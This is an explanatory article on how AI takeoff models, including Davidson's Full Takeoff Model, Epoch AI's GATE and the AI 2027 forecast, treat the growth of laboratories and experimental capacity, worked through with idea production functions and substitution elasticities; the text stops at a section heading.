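# How AI takeoff models treat the growth of laboratories and other experimental capacity

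## What is experimental capacity, and why does its growth rate matter?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human work to far exceeding human abilities. Researchers model this period mathematically to estimate how long it might last and how much it might speed up science and the economy. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*). A related term, explosive growth, refers to the whole economy. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy and a later review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu both set the threshold at ten times historic rates, or 30% a year (cited in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*). World output would double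 every two to three years at that pace.

Most arguments for a fast takeoff start from the supply of researchers. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. The same reasoning applies to the rest of science, which employs about 10 million people according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

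Mathematicians and philosophers could use help from digital researchers at once. But a chemist also needs reactors, a drug developer needs patients and an aircraft designer needs a wind tunnel, and nobody can copy these like software. 80,000 Hours expects that digital scientists will soon be held back by their inability to act in the physical world. Erdil and Besiroglu's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), treats physical bottlenecks in production as an open question. Anyone who models a takeoff must therefore assume something, explicitly or implicitly, about what the new researchers will experiment with.

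### Stock, hours and flow

Experimental capacity is the number of physical experiments that existing laboratories, instruments, pilot plants and test sites can run per year. It is a flow, like the number of passengers an airline can carry in a year. The corresponding stock is research capital: the buildings, instruments, robots and, in AI research, computer chips that experiments need. Utilisation, the share of the time in which the equipment is in use, links the two:

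experiments per year = number of instruments × hours each one runs per year ÷ hours per experiment

A laboratory with ten instruments, where each experiment occupies one instrument for eight hours, can run 2,500 experiments a year if its staff work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. If robots run the same instruments for all 168 hours of each of those weeks, it can run 10,500, or 4.2 times as many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the ratio for robots compared with human employees nearer five, since robots take no holidays or sick leave. The laboratory can make this gain only once, because the instruments are then already running all week.

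Building more instruments has no such ceiling in the near term. Suppose the owners keep the 40-hour week but double the number of instruments every two years. After four years capacity has risen fourfold, about the same gain as running the original instruments around the clock. After ten years it has risen 32-fold, to 80,000 experiments a year, and switching to a 168-hour week would then raise it to 336,000. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an Oxford institute, makes a similar distinction for industry in general. It says that directing human workers better raises output until they reach their natural limits, whereas robots that build robots can double their number repeatedly.

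Experiments can also change in size and in the hours they take. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) count the number of near-frontier AI experiments as research computing power divided by the computing power of a frontier training run, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a frontier training run comes to need ten times the computing power and the stock of research chips stays the same, a company can run a tenth as many of these experiments. If its researchers learn to extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. Research capital and experimental capacity can therefore move in opposite directions, and a model that tracks only the stock of capital leaves this out.

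A count of experiments per year also leaves out how long each one takes. Ten clinics that run one-year drug trials side by side complete ten trials a year, but the first results arrive only after a year. If a second trial depends on the result of the first, adding an eleventh clinic does not let it start any sooner.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity growing at a steady continuous rate g has a doubling time of about 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Published growth figures usually give r, the increase over a full year, which can be converted to g by taking the natural logarithm of 1 + r. The two rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but they diverge as it gets faster. For example, a quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, but its continuous rate is 69.3%.

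| Growth over a year | Continuous rate g | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 41% | 34.7% | 2 years | 32 |
| 100% | 69.3% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The last two rows show why the assumed growth rate matters. Assuming a doubling time of one year instead of two gives 32 times as many laboratories after a decade. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also uses doubling times to classify takeoffs. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

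### The idea production function

To connect experiments with progress, modellers use an idea production function: an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research inputs and the level of technology already reached. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a standard version:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much output an economy gets from given inputs. "Growth of A" means its proportional growth, such as 1% a year. S is research effort, which in the simplest versions is the number of researchers. The constant α converts effort into progress and sets the units.

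The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of research depends on the number of people working at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of research. Below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because two teams make the same discovery. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.75, a common assumption, a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up research only about 32-fold.

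The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, the "fishing out" effect. For λ = 0.75, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put β at 2.4 for the aggregate economy between 1930 and 2015. With these values, each doubling of A requires about nine times the research effort to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. (Whitfill and Wu write the equation for the absolute increase in A and use an exponent φ, which equals 1 − β.)

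If β is positive, a constant research effort gives ever slower percentage growth, because A keeps rising and A^(−β) keeps falling. Steady progress requires S to grow just fast enough to offset the fall, which happens when λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

long-run growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of S

With the values above, 4% annual growth in researchers sustains 1.25% annual growth in technology. A one-time jump in S speeds up progress for a while, until the fishing-out effect offsets it. Only continued growth in S sustains the faster pace. The same holds for laboratories as far as they form part of S, so a single switch to round-the-clock operation matters less in the long run than the rate at which new laboratories open.

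Not all economists accept this equation. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews some growth models in which more research effort brings the rate of progress closer to a fixed maximum but never beyond it, perhaps because some experiments must be done in sequence. The historical record does not settle the matter. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio of λ to β but could not tell whether both are high or both very low. If both are very low, extra laboratories and researchers would do little to raise the long-run rate of progress.

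### How far thinking can replace experiments

So far, research effort, S, has been a single quantity. To include laboratories, a modeller splits S into cognitive labour, C, which humans and AI systems supply, and research capital, K. The result then depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Trammell and Korinek (2020), an earlier and more introductory version of the same review, explains σ through prices. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, buyers increase the quantity they use of it, relative to the other, by σ%. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels.

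The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs:

S = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much research capital counts. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas form, S = K^a × C^(1−a).

An example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so that S also starts at 1. Cognitive labour then grows enormously while the laboratories do not grow.

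| Elasticity σ | S when C reaches 100 | S when C reaches 1 million | Gain from then doubling K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 41% |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 | 0.08% |

When the elasticity of substitution between thinking and laboratories is below 1, the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. In this example, a million times more thinking doesn't quite double research effort, and almost every further gain has to come from laboratories. When the elasticity is exactly 1, more thinking always helps, but each tenfold increase multiplies research effort by only about three in the example. Above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes, so with enough thinking, researchers can do without further laboratories.

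Whitfill and Wu set out the arguments on both sides for AI research. Researchers with more time to think can replace some equipment with thought by designing experiments more carefully, choosing among them better and testing ideas at small scale first. Sceptics answer that ideas eventually need testing, and that the decisive tests take a great deal of computing power. Outside AI, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds reanalysis of existing data and simulation as substitutes for new experiments, and names synthetic biology and materials science among the fields where simulation could help. Its formula for research with physical inputs nevertheless uses σ = 1. The growth model in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), whose two inputs are computing capital and scientists, also uses σ = 1, and the paper therefore tests how sensitive the model is to this choice.

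Assuming a single value of σ over such a range is bold. Trammell and Korinek note that substitution between labour and capital in general may be easy when one is abundant and hard when the other is. Researchers can measure σ only near the mixes of people and equipment that laboratories have used, but a takeoff model applies that value to mixes that may be thousands or millions of times more lopsided.

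### Research capital: absent, fixed or growing

With these pieces in hand, a modeller has three options for research capital.

The simplest approach is to leave experimental capacity out of the model, so that S equals C. Progress then depends on cognitive labour alone, and a shortage of laboratories cannot slow it. In the Cobb-Douglas form, this means setting the weight a to zero.

A modeller can also include research capital but hold it fixed. Whitfill and Wu do this because they ask whether better software alone could accelerate AI progress in the short run. Over a period of months, this is a natural simplification because few laboratories or chip factories are built in that time, but over a decade it is a strong assumption. How much the fixed stock matters depends on σ. If σ is above 1, a model with fixed laboratories eventually behaves much like a model without any, but if σ is below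 1, the fixed laboratories cap research effort.

Finally, research capital can grow. The modeller must then say how fast, and the answer depends on where the new laboratories come from.

Experimental capacity can grow through reallocation, when society moves existing investment, buildings and workers into research. Suppose an economy of constant size spends 2 units a year on laboratories, and a tenth of all laboratory equipment wears out each year. The stock settles at 20 units, where purchases just replace what wears out. If investors then raise spending to 10 units a year, the stock at first grows at 40% a year. But wear rises with the stock, and after ten years growth has slowed to about 4% a year. The stock eventually levels off near 100 units. Higher spending can raise this limit, but only until laboratories receive all the investment the economy can spare.

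Self-reproduction works differently. Here machines build more machines, including those that do the work for which a factory now needs people. Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe such capital with a short equation, in which m is the number of machines that one machine can build per year, s the share of output that goes back into new machines, and d the share of machines that wears out:

growth rate of the machine stock = s × m − d

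With m = 1, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the stock also grows at 40% a year, as the laboratories did after the rise in spending, but here the rate stays constant because every new machine adds to the capacity to build. The stock doubles every 1.7 years and reaches 55 times its initial size after ten years, compared with 3.5 times under reallocation. If the owners reinvest everything (s = 1), the growth rate rises to its upper limit of 90%. This limit is the maximum self-reproduction rate, or Von Neumann growth rate, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines for a whole economy as the fastest growth possible when all output is reinvested.

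Today's economy cannot grow in this way because an extra factory produces nothing without staff and, as Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "you cannot manufacture new workers". The two sources of growth would probably follow one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects people to move into running experiments first, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and robots to take over that work later. The two can look alike in the data for the first few years, as the 40% in both examples shows, but they lead to very different numbers of laboratories after a decade. Even under self-reproduction, laboratories double as fast as machines in general only if a constant share of the machines goes into research and a laboratory is no harder to build than the average factory.

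## Which takeoff models include laboratories, and which leave them out?

The older arguments for explosive growth treat laboratories, factories and warehouses as a single stock of capital, so a laboratory is as easy to build as a warehouse. Later models describe AI research in more detail. Some include separate equipment for chip designers, and some treat computer chips as the equipment of the people who write AI software. Most of these later models leave out research in other sciences.

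### One stock of capital

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth and Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review both rely on reinvestment. The argument starts from a production function that most growth economists use:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much capital matters. If AI systems and robots did all the work, investors could buy more labour just as they buy more capital, and doubling both would double output. The economy would then grow like any self-reproducing stock of machines, at the rate s × m − d, where s is the share of output reinvested, m is the yield of each machine, and d is the rate of wear.

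Research can raise the yield. If owners reinvest half of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, doubling the yield from 0.4 to 0.8 raises growth from 15% to 35% a year. A larger economy can also pay for more research, so the growth rate can keep rising.

This reasoning has a precedent in economic history. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the growth rate of the human population over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size at the time. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and so allowed more people to be fed. In the AI version, investment in machines takes the place of births.

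The argument includes laboratories only as an unnamed part of the capital stock, K. In the usual equation for capital, investment adds to the stock immediately, so a building starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. Saving, output and depreciation limit the growth of K, but construction time does not. Erdil and Besiroglu left open the question of physical bottlenecks, and anyone who wants to study them has to add them to the equation.

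### Equipment for chip research in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, focuses on AI research. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Among the simulations that reach full automation by 2100, the median time is 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.8 and 12.5 years.

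AI's abilities in this model depend on effective compute, which is the amount of calculation in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. Companies can raise it by spending more on chips, by designing chips that calculate more per dollar, or by writing better software. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation.

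Open Philanthropy's report models chip research with three inputs: human labour, AI labour and physical capital. Machines and equipment perform a fixed share of the research tasks, which neither people nor AI systems can take over. Without more equipment, the rate of research therefore has a ceiling, even if all cognitive work is automated and the number of AI researchers is unlimited. The report puts this ceiling at about 100 times the initial rate of chip research, compared with about 6 times the initial level for GDP. Davidson calls these figures a "wild guess".

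A hundredfold ceiling is generous, because a laboratory that switches from a 40-hour week to continuous operation gains only a factor of four or five. To reach a hundred, chip researchers would need another factor of 20 or more from the same instruments, for instance through simulation or a better choice of experiments. Where the instruments already run day and night, as in many chip factories, nearly all of the hundredfold gain would have to come from such methods.

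The amount of equipment can also grow. In the model, the labour and capital in chip research grow by about 4% a year until companies and governments "wake up" to the economic potential of AI, which happens once AI can automate a few per cent of tasks. After that they grow by about 17% a year, doubling every four years, and capital grows somewhat faster once the wider economy accelerates. Open Philanthropy's report bases the 17% figure on an informal look at the history of chip research, research in other fields, and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

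Davidson also caps total spending on chip research at 1% of world GDP, but the cap hardly matters in a short takeoff. When he wrote, annual spending was below $100 billion and 1% of world GDP was about $1 trillion, so spending could rise at least tenfold before reaching the cap. At 17% a year, that would take more than 13 years, or about 16 if GDP meanwhile grows at 3%. The assumed growth rate is a much tighter limit, because equipment that grows at 17% a year increases by only two thirds in three years. Most of the acceleration in chip research during a three-year takeoff must therefore come from AI labour, and so depends on the guess about how much that labour can do with nearly the same equipment.

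Extra spending takes effect slowly because chip progress in the model depends on cumulative spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending produces about five doublings of computing power per dollar, but when annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. Davidson also adds a delay between chip research and the production of state-of-the-art chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories. His summary mentions no such delay for research equipment.

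Open Philanthropy's report does not model the automation of research in general, and its model has no laboratories for the rest of science. Without AI, GDP grows at about 3% a year from a growing workforce and general technological progress, and automation of goods and services adds to this. The model also ignores delays in putting AI to use. In the median simulation, world output doubles in 0.7 years shortly before full automation, and Davidson himself considers the model's GDP growth too high.

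He also tested which assumptions matter most for the speed of takeoff by changing each from a conservative to an aggressive value. The seven he lists include the computing power needed to train human-level AI and the returns to software research, but not the growth of research equipment. This ranking holds only within the ranges he tried. Elsewhere in the report, he warns that the need for physical experiments might hold back chip progress even after AI can do all cognitive work.

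### Research spending in GATE

The research institute Epoch AI, which programmed the Full Takeoff Model, later published its own model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025). An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computer chips, other capital, chip research and software research, so as to make people as well off as possible over time. Progress in chip technology follows an idea production function whose only research input is money:

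growth of H = θ × (research spending)^λ × H^(−φ)

H is the computing power that a dollar buys, θ sets the pace, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. Software has an equation of the same form. Neither equation separates spending on scientists, AI systems and instruments. Epoch AI used total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. Users who expect bottlenecks can lower λ.

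Lowering λ is a crude way to model a shortage of laboratories. With λ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in spending always makes research 3.2 times as fast, whether the increase came yesterday or ten years ago. If laboratories were the bottleneck, the effect would start small and grow as new ones opened.

Epoch AI's authors do restrict how fast the planner can expand chips and general capital. They use adjustment costs, which raise the price of each unit when investment is fast relative to the existing stock. If x is the amount of new equipment bought in a year divided by the existing stock, their formulas imply these multiples of the normal price:

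general capital: 1 + a × x ÷ 2

chips: [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

The parameter a is roughly the number of years in which the stock can double without serious extra cost, and it can differ between general capital and chips. The exponent χ (chi) makes the price of chips rise more steeply, and *GATE* considers values above 2. The following table uses illustrative values of a = 2 years for general capital, and a = 1 year and χ = 3 for chips.

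| New equipment per year, as a share of the existing stock | Price multiple, general capital | Price multiple, chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 300% | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The costs are steep partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. But the formulas represent this delay as a higher price. A planner who pays seven times the normal price can buy chips at a rate of three times the existing stock per year, and the chips start to work at once. Adjustment costs therefore only discourage a sudden expansion, which in reality is impossible for a time because a new factory can't open next month at any price.

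Research spending has no adjustment cost at all. The planner can multiply it overnight, as if empty laboratories with trained staff stood ready.

*GATE* applies better software to all existing chips immediately but better hardware only to new ones, which delays the effect of hardware improvements. About 30% of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year, so if the total stock stays constant, new designs take a little over two years to replace half of it.

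In Epoch AI's model, technology outside AI does not progress. Epoch AI leaves idea production beyond AI hardware and software to future work, partly for mathematical reasons. If AI also accelerated general research, many parameter values would produce unbounded growth, and the planner's problem would become hard to analyse. Epoch AI acknowledges that the omission may make its estimates of AI's economic effects too conservative. The omission also removes any need to model laboratories in chemistry or biology. Physical experiments appear only in the discussion of limitations, as a costly source of training data.

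*GATE* also leaves out robots. It does not separate manual from cognitive work, and its tasks differ only in how much computing power it takes to automate them. With enough computing power, the model automates a laboratory technician's manual work in the same way as a scientist's reasoning.

### Computing clusters as laboratories

AI researchers usually test an idea for a better algorithm by training a model and measuring the result. This takes chips, electricity and time, much as testing a new catalyst takes a reactor. The Full Takeoff Model therefore gives computing power for experiments the same role in software research that equipment has in chip research, and a shortage of computing power can slow progress.

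In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe how a company uses such a laboratory. The company puts most of its computing power into one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team runs one small training experiment a week and tests its code in even smaller runs between experiments. The best ideas advance to larger experiments and finally to the main training run. While one team writes code, another team's experiment uses the chips. These laboratories already run through the night, so they would gain little from longer hours.

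Computing power is easier to reassign than the equipment used in chemistry or biology. A company can move a whole cluster from one research question to another within hours. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that once AI writes code quickly, a company could temporarily give its most important team all of its research computing power instead of a fifth, and that team would progress about five times as fast. Laboratory equipment is more specialized. A wind tunnel cannot test a drug, so a country may double its stock of scientific equipment and still lack the one instrument that its biologists need.

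Chips also run the AI researchers, so in AI research, thinking and experimenting compete for the same chips, and a modeller can describe both with one growth rate. A model of chemistry research needs at least two, because more chips allow more thinking and simulation but don't add reactors.

Better software also increases what existing chips can do. *GATE* cites estimates that the raw computing power needed to reach a given benchmark result halves every 9 to 16 months. The same cluster can therefore repeat last year's experiments with less computing power. Chemists can also miniaturise some experiments, but they usually have to buy new equipment to do so.

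Computing experiments can also be easier to speed up than laboratory experiments. More chips can shorten a training run, although *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph which found that moving data between chips severely limits this in the largest runs. A second incubator, by contrast, does not make cells divide faster. An AI system can also prepare, start, monitor and stop a computing experiment on its own, while a person or a robot still has to handle the samples in a chemistry laboratory.

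Research capital is therefore unusually flexible in a model where chips are the only laboratory. Modellers who applied the results to biology would probably underestimate how much equipment shortages slow research.

### Models with a fixed stock of chips

Several models ask whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Ord shows how their equations work. All research labour comes from AI systems and equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A. Putting this labour into the idea production function gives:

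growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

δ is a constant, and λ and β are again the exponents for stepping on toes and fishing out. If λ is greater than β, progress accelerates even when C never changes, because each improvement adds more AI labour than the next improvement requires. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. More chips raise the speed at the start but do not decide between the two outcomes.

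According to Open Philanthropy's report, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. That is close to the threshold of 1, above which progress accelerates if labour is the only input. Davidson calls the underlying estimate of spending growth shaky, and sees about a 65% chance of a temporary software explosion on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

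In this equation, chips run AI researchers but no experiments. Fixing C limits how much thinking the AI researchers can do, but testing new ideas requires no resources. A model can also fix the computing power available for experiments, as Whitfill and Wu do, and then a shortage of tests can slow research. "Fixed compute" can refer to either assumption.

Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), holds the stock of chips fixed and leaves out new chip factories and their construction times. Ord notes that the simulation combines human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as AI becomes more efficient.

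Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume no increase in training compute. They argue that companies can apply better algorithms almost immediately but need substantial time to produce better hardware at scale, so they leave out the growth of research capital.

Their forecast starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding work of the best human engineer faster and more cheaply. For each further milestone, they estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of hardware and how much AI would speed them up. Humans would need a median of four years to get from the superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, unless the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. The next two steps would take humans 19 and 95 years. But in the forecast, AI speeds up research fivefold at the start, then 25-fold, 250-fold and 2,000-fold, so the median time for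 all three steps is about one year.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, superhuman coders write code about 100 times as fast as people, but research as a whole speeds up only fivefold because the coders still wait for experiments to finish on a fixed stock of chips. Part of the fivefold gain comes from using those chips better. Smaller experiments contribute an estimated factor of 1.2 to 2, and less wasted computing time contributes another 1.2 to 2. Experimental capacity can therefore grow in the forecast even though research capital stays constant.

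Kokotajlo and Lifland rely mainly on surveys to estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour they work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would cut their speed to 60% of its current level. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on computing power, and extrapolated to about 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% gives a speed-up of about seven times. More copies and better researchers raise the speed-up to about 25 times.

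This is thin evidence for such an important number. The two authors also multiplied separate estimates for each way in which such AI systems could save time and computing power, and got a speed-up of 417, which they rejected as too high. The results of the two methods differ by a factor of about 16, and much of the forecast depends on which one is used.

The forecast's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, far beyond the short period for which a fixed stock of chips is a natural simplification. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had announced a revised model of timelines and takeoff, the AI Futures Model, which may not keep the fixed hardware of the April 2025 forecast.

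Equations like the one for A also leave out the time that each improvement takes to have an effect. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. If each round takes at least a month, no more than twelve rounds fit into a year, and AI capability at the end of the year is finite, however large the individual steps are. A curve that rises to infinity at a particular date requires generation times that shrink towards zero. A feedback loop that depends on a newly built laboratory cannot have a generation time shorter than the construction time, though growth can still be extremely fast.

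### Links between hardware, software and the economy

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) replace the single loop with an innovation network that connects hardware, software and the rest of the economy. Progress in one technology makes research on the others more productive. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software, and better software lets the same chips run still more researchers. Progress elsewhere in the economy can also contribute, for example if a richer economy buys more chips.

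An invented example with two technologies shows how such links add up. Suppose AI research labour grows at 10% a year. In the long run, each technology grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of research effort. If this ratio is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for hardware, software improves by 6% a year and hardware by 5%. Neither alone would maintain the 10% growth of AI labour. But AI labour depends on software multiplied by hardware, so the two growth rates add up to 11%. This is more than the initial 10%, so growth accelerates.

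Suppose hardware research also needs laboratory equipment, with a weight of 0.4 in a Cobb-Douglas formula, and nobody builds any more of it. Research effort on hardware then grows at only 6% a year, and hardware itself at 3%. Adding the 6% from software gives 9% growth in AI labour, and the acceleration disappears. To keep AI labour growing at 10%, the equipment would have to grow at 5% a year. Slow laboratory construction in one field of a network can therefore stop an acceleration that depends on several fields.

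An important modelling choice is therefore whether research in such a network needs physical capital. In Ord's description of the work of Davidson and his co-authors, AI does research as well as people do, and its labour equals computing power times software efficiency. This software equation omits laboratory equipment and gives computing power no separate role in experiments, so it leaves out the cluster on which a software developer runs new ideas. It also does not show what chip designers or chemists elsewhere in the network would need.

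### Comparison of the models

In this table, "silent" means that the equations or the description of the model contain no corresponding term.

| Model | Research inputs | Assumed growth of research capital | Construction delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment argument of Davidson (2021) and of Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | Labour and general capital; silent on laboratories | Grows with reinvested output | None in the basic capital equation |
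| Full Takeoff Model, chip research | Human labour, AI labour, equipment | About 4% a year, later 17% or somewhat more; spending capped at 1% of world GDP | Delay between research and new chips; silent on research equipment |
| Full Takeoff Model, software research | Human labour, AI labour, computing power for experiments | World spending on chips doubles about every three years; better chips add to this | Same delay for new chip designs |
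| *GATE* | Research spending | Silent on laboratories; research spending can rise at once | None; fast expansion of chips and general capital costs more |
| Forethought's software simulation | Human labour, AI labour | Stock of chips fixed | None, since nobody adds chips |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Human labour, AI labour, computing power for experiments | No growth in computing power | None, since nobody adds chips |
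| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), software equation | AI labour, equal to computing power times software efficiency | Silent on laboratories; Ord holds computing power constant | None in the equation |

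## How much does progress slow when laboratories cannot keep up?

Suppose AI systems could do unlimited scientific thinking from tomorrow, while the world's laboratories stayed as they are. If research consisted only of thinking, it could speed up without limit. If it also needs laboratories, the speedup depends on how large a part they play in research today and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between thinking and laboratories.

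### The ceiling with fixed laboratories

Measure thinking (C), laboratories (K) and research effort (S) relative to their present amounts, so that all three start at 1. If σ is below 1, the term for thinking in the constant-elasticity formula for S shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes unlimited. Only the term for laboratories remains, with its weight a:

ceiling on S = K × (1 ÷ a)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

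With equal weights, a = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so research effort can at most double. At σ = 0.8, the exponent is 4, so research effort can grow to at most 16 times today's level. The exponent goes to infinity as σ rises toward 1, and at σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling.

An elasticity of σ = 0.5 describes, for example, a project that takes six months of thinking and then six months at the bench. Unlimited thinking removes the first six months but doesn't shorten the bench work, so the team completes projects twice as fast. With a higher elasticity, extra thinking also saves some of the bench work.

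In practice the weights are probably unequal. If research organisations spend their money efficiently, a equals the share of research spending that goes to laboratories. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) similarly uses the cost shares of different tasks to derive a ceiling for the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) cites American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. That would leave about 30% for equipment, materials and buildings. But some of the labour is done by technicians who handle samples and machines, so the physical share is higher until robots can do their work.

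| Elasticity σ | Ceiling if laboratories are 30% of research spending | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 123 | 16 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | about 51,000 | 512 | 25 |
| 1 or more | none | none | none |

Moving σ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the equal-weight ceiling from 16 to 512, and economists cannot measure σ that precisely. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a range of economic estimates that corresponds to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would put the equal-weight ceiling between 2 and 100. He also quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, while Jones and Tonetti cite one of 0.4 to 0.5. These figures describe the production of goods and services, and σ in a laboratory could be quite different.

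The ceiling applies to research effort, and research speed rises less than proportionally with effort. With λ = 0.75, sixteen times the effort makes research eight times as fast at first, so technology that now advances by 1.25% a year would advance by 10%. But with fixed laboratories, effort then stays at its ceiling while new ideas become harder to find. With β = 2.4, growth falls to 2.9% after ten years and returns to 1.25% after 29. The first decade would bring about as much progress as 41 years at the current rate. At σ = 0.5, it would bring only about 14 years' worth.

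MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, and they expect the number of experiments to grow. If it did not, even unlimited thinking could produce that much progress in a decade only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, were at least about 0.89 with equal weights on the two, or 0.82 if laboratories make up 30% of spending.

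### When laboratories grow

Once thinking is abundant and σ is below 1, research effort is a fixed multiple of the stock of laboratories and grows at the same rate. Since technology in the long run grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of research effort, it follows that:

doubling time of technology = (β ÷ λ) × doubling time of laboratories

With a ratio β ÷ λ of 3, the rule gives these values:

| Laboratories double every | Technology doubles every |
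|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years |
| 5 years | 15 years |
| 20 years | 60 years |

Technology now improves by 1.25% a year, which doubles it about every 55 years. If laboratories doubled only every 20 years, abundant AI thinking would therefore speed up progress for some decades, after which progress would be slightly slower than it is today.

If laboratories grow more slowly than thinking and the elasticity σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as laboratories do, and the value of σ affects just the size of the initial jump. If σ is exactly 1, growth in thinking counts as well. With a weight of 0.3 on laboratories, research effort then grows at 0.7 times the growth rate of thinking plus 0.3 times that of laboratories, so fast enough growth in thinking can make up for laboratories that never expand. Two modellers who choose 0.9 and 1 for σ may therefore agree about the first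 years but disagree completely about the long run.

A decade is too short for technology to reach its long-run growth rate, so the next table shows how many years of normal progress the first ten years would bring. It assumes unlimited thinking from the first day, equal weights, λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and normal progress of 1.25% a year.

| Laboratories | Normal years of progress in a decade, σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
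|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14 | 41 |
| Double every 20 years | 15 | 44 |
| Double every 5 years | 21 | 55 |
| Double every year | 97 | 148 |

When laboratories grow slowly, most of the gain comes from using the existing ones better, and σ matters most. Doubling the stock every five years adds only 7 to 14 normal years of progress, partly because most of the new laboratories open late in the decade. With annual doubling, the decade brings roughly a century of progress even at σ = 0.5. All these figures would be lower if they accounted for experiments with a minimum duration.

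### Where the ratio of 3 comes from

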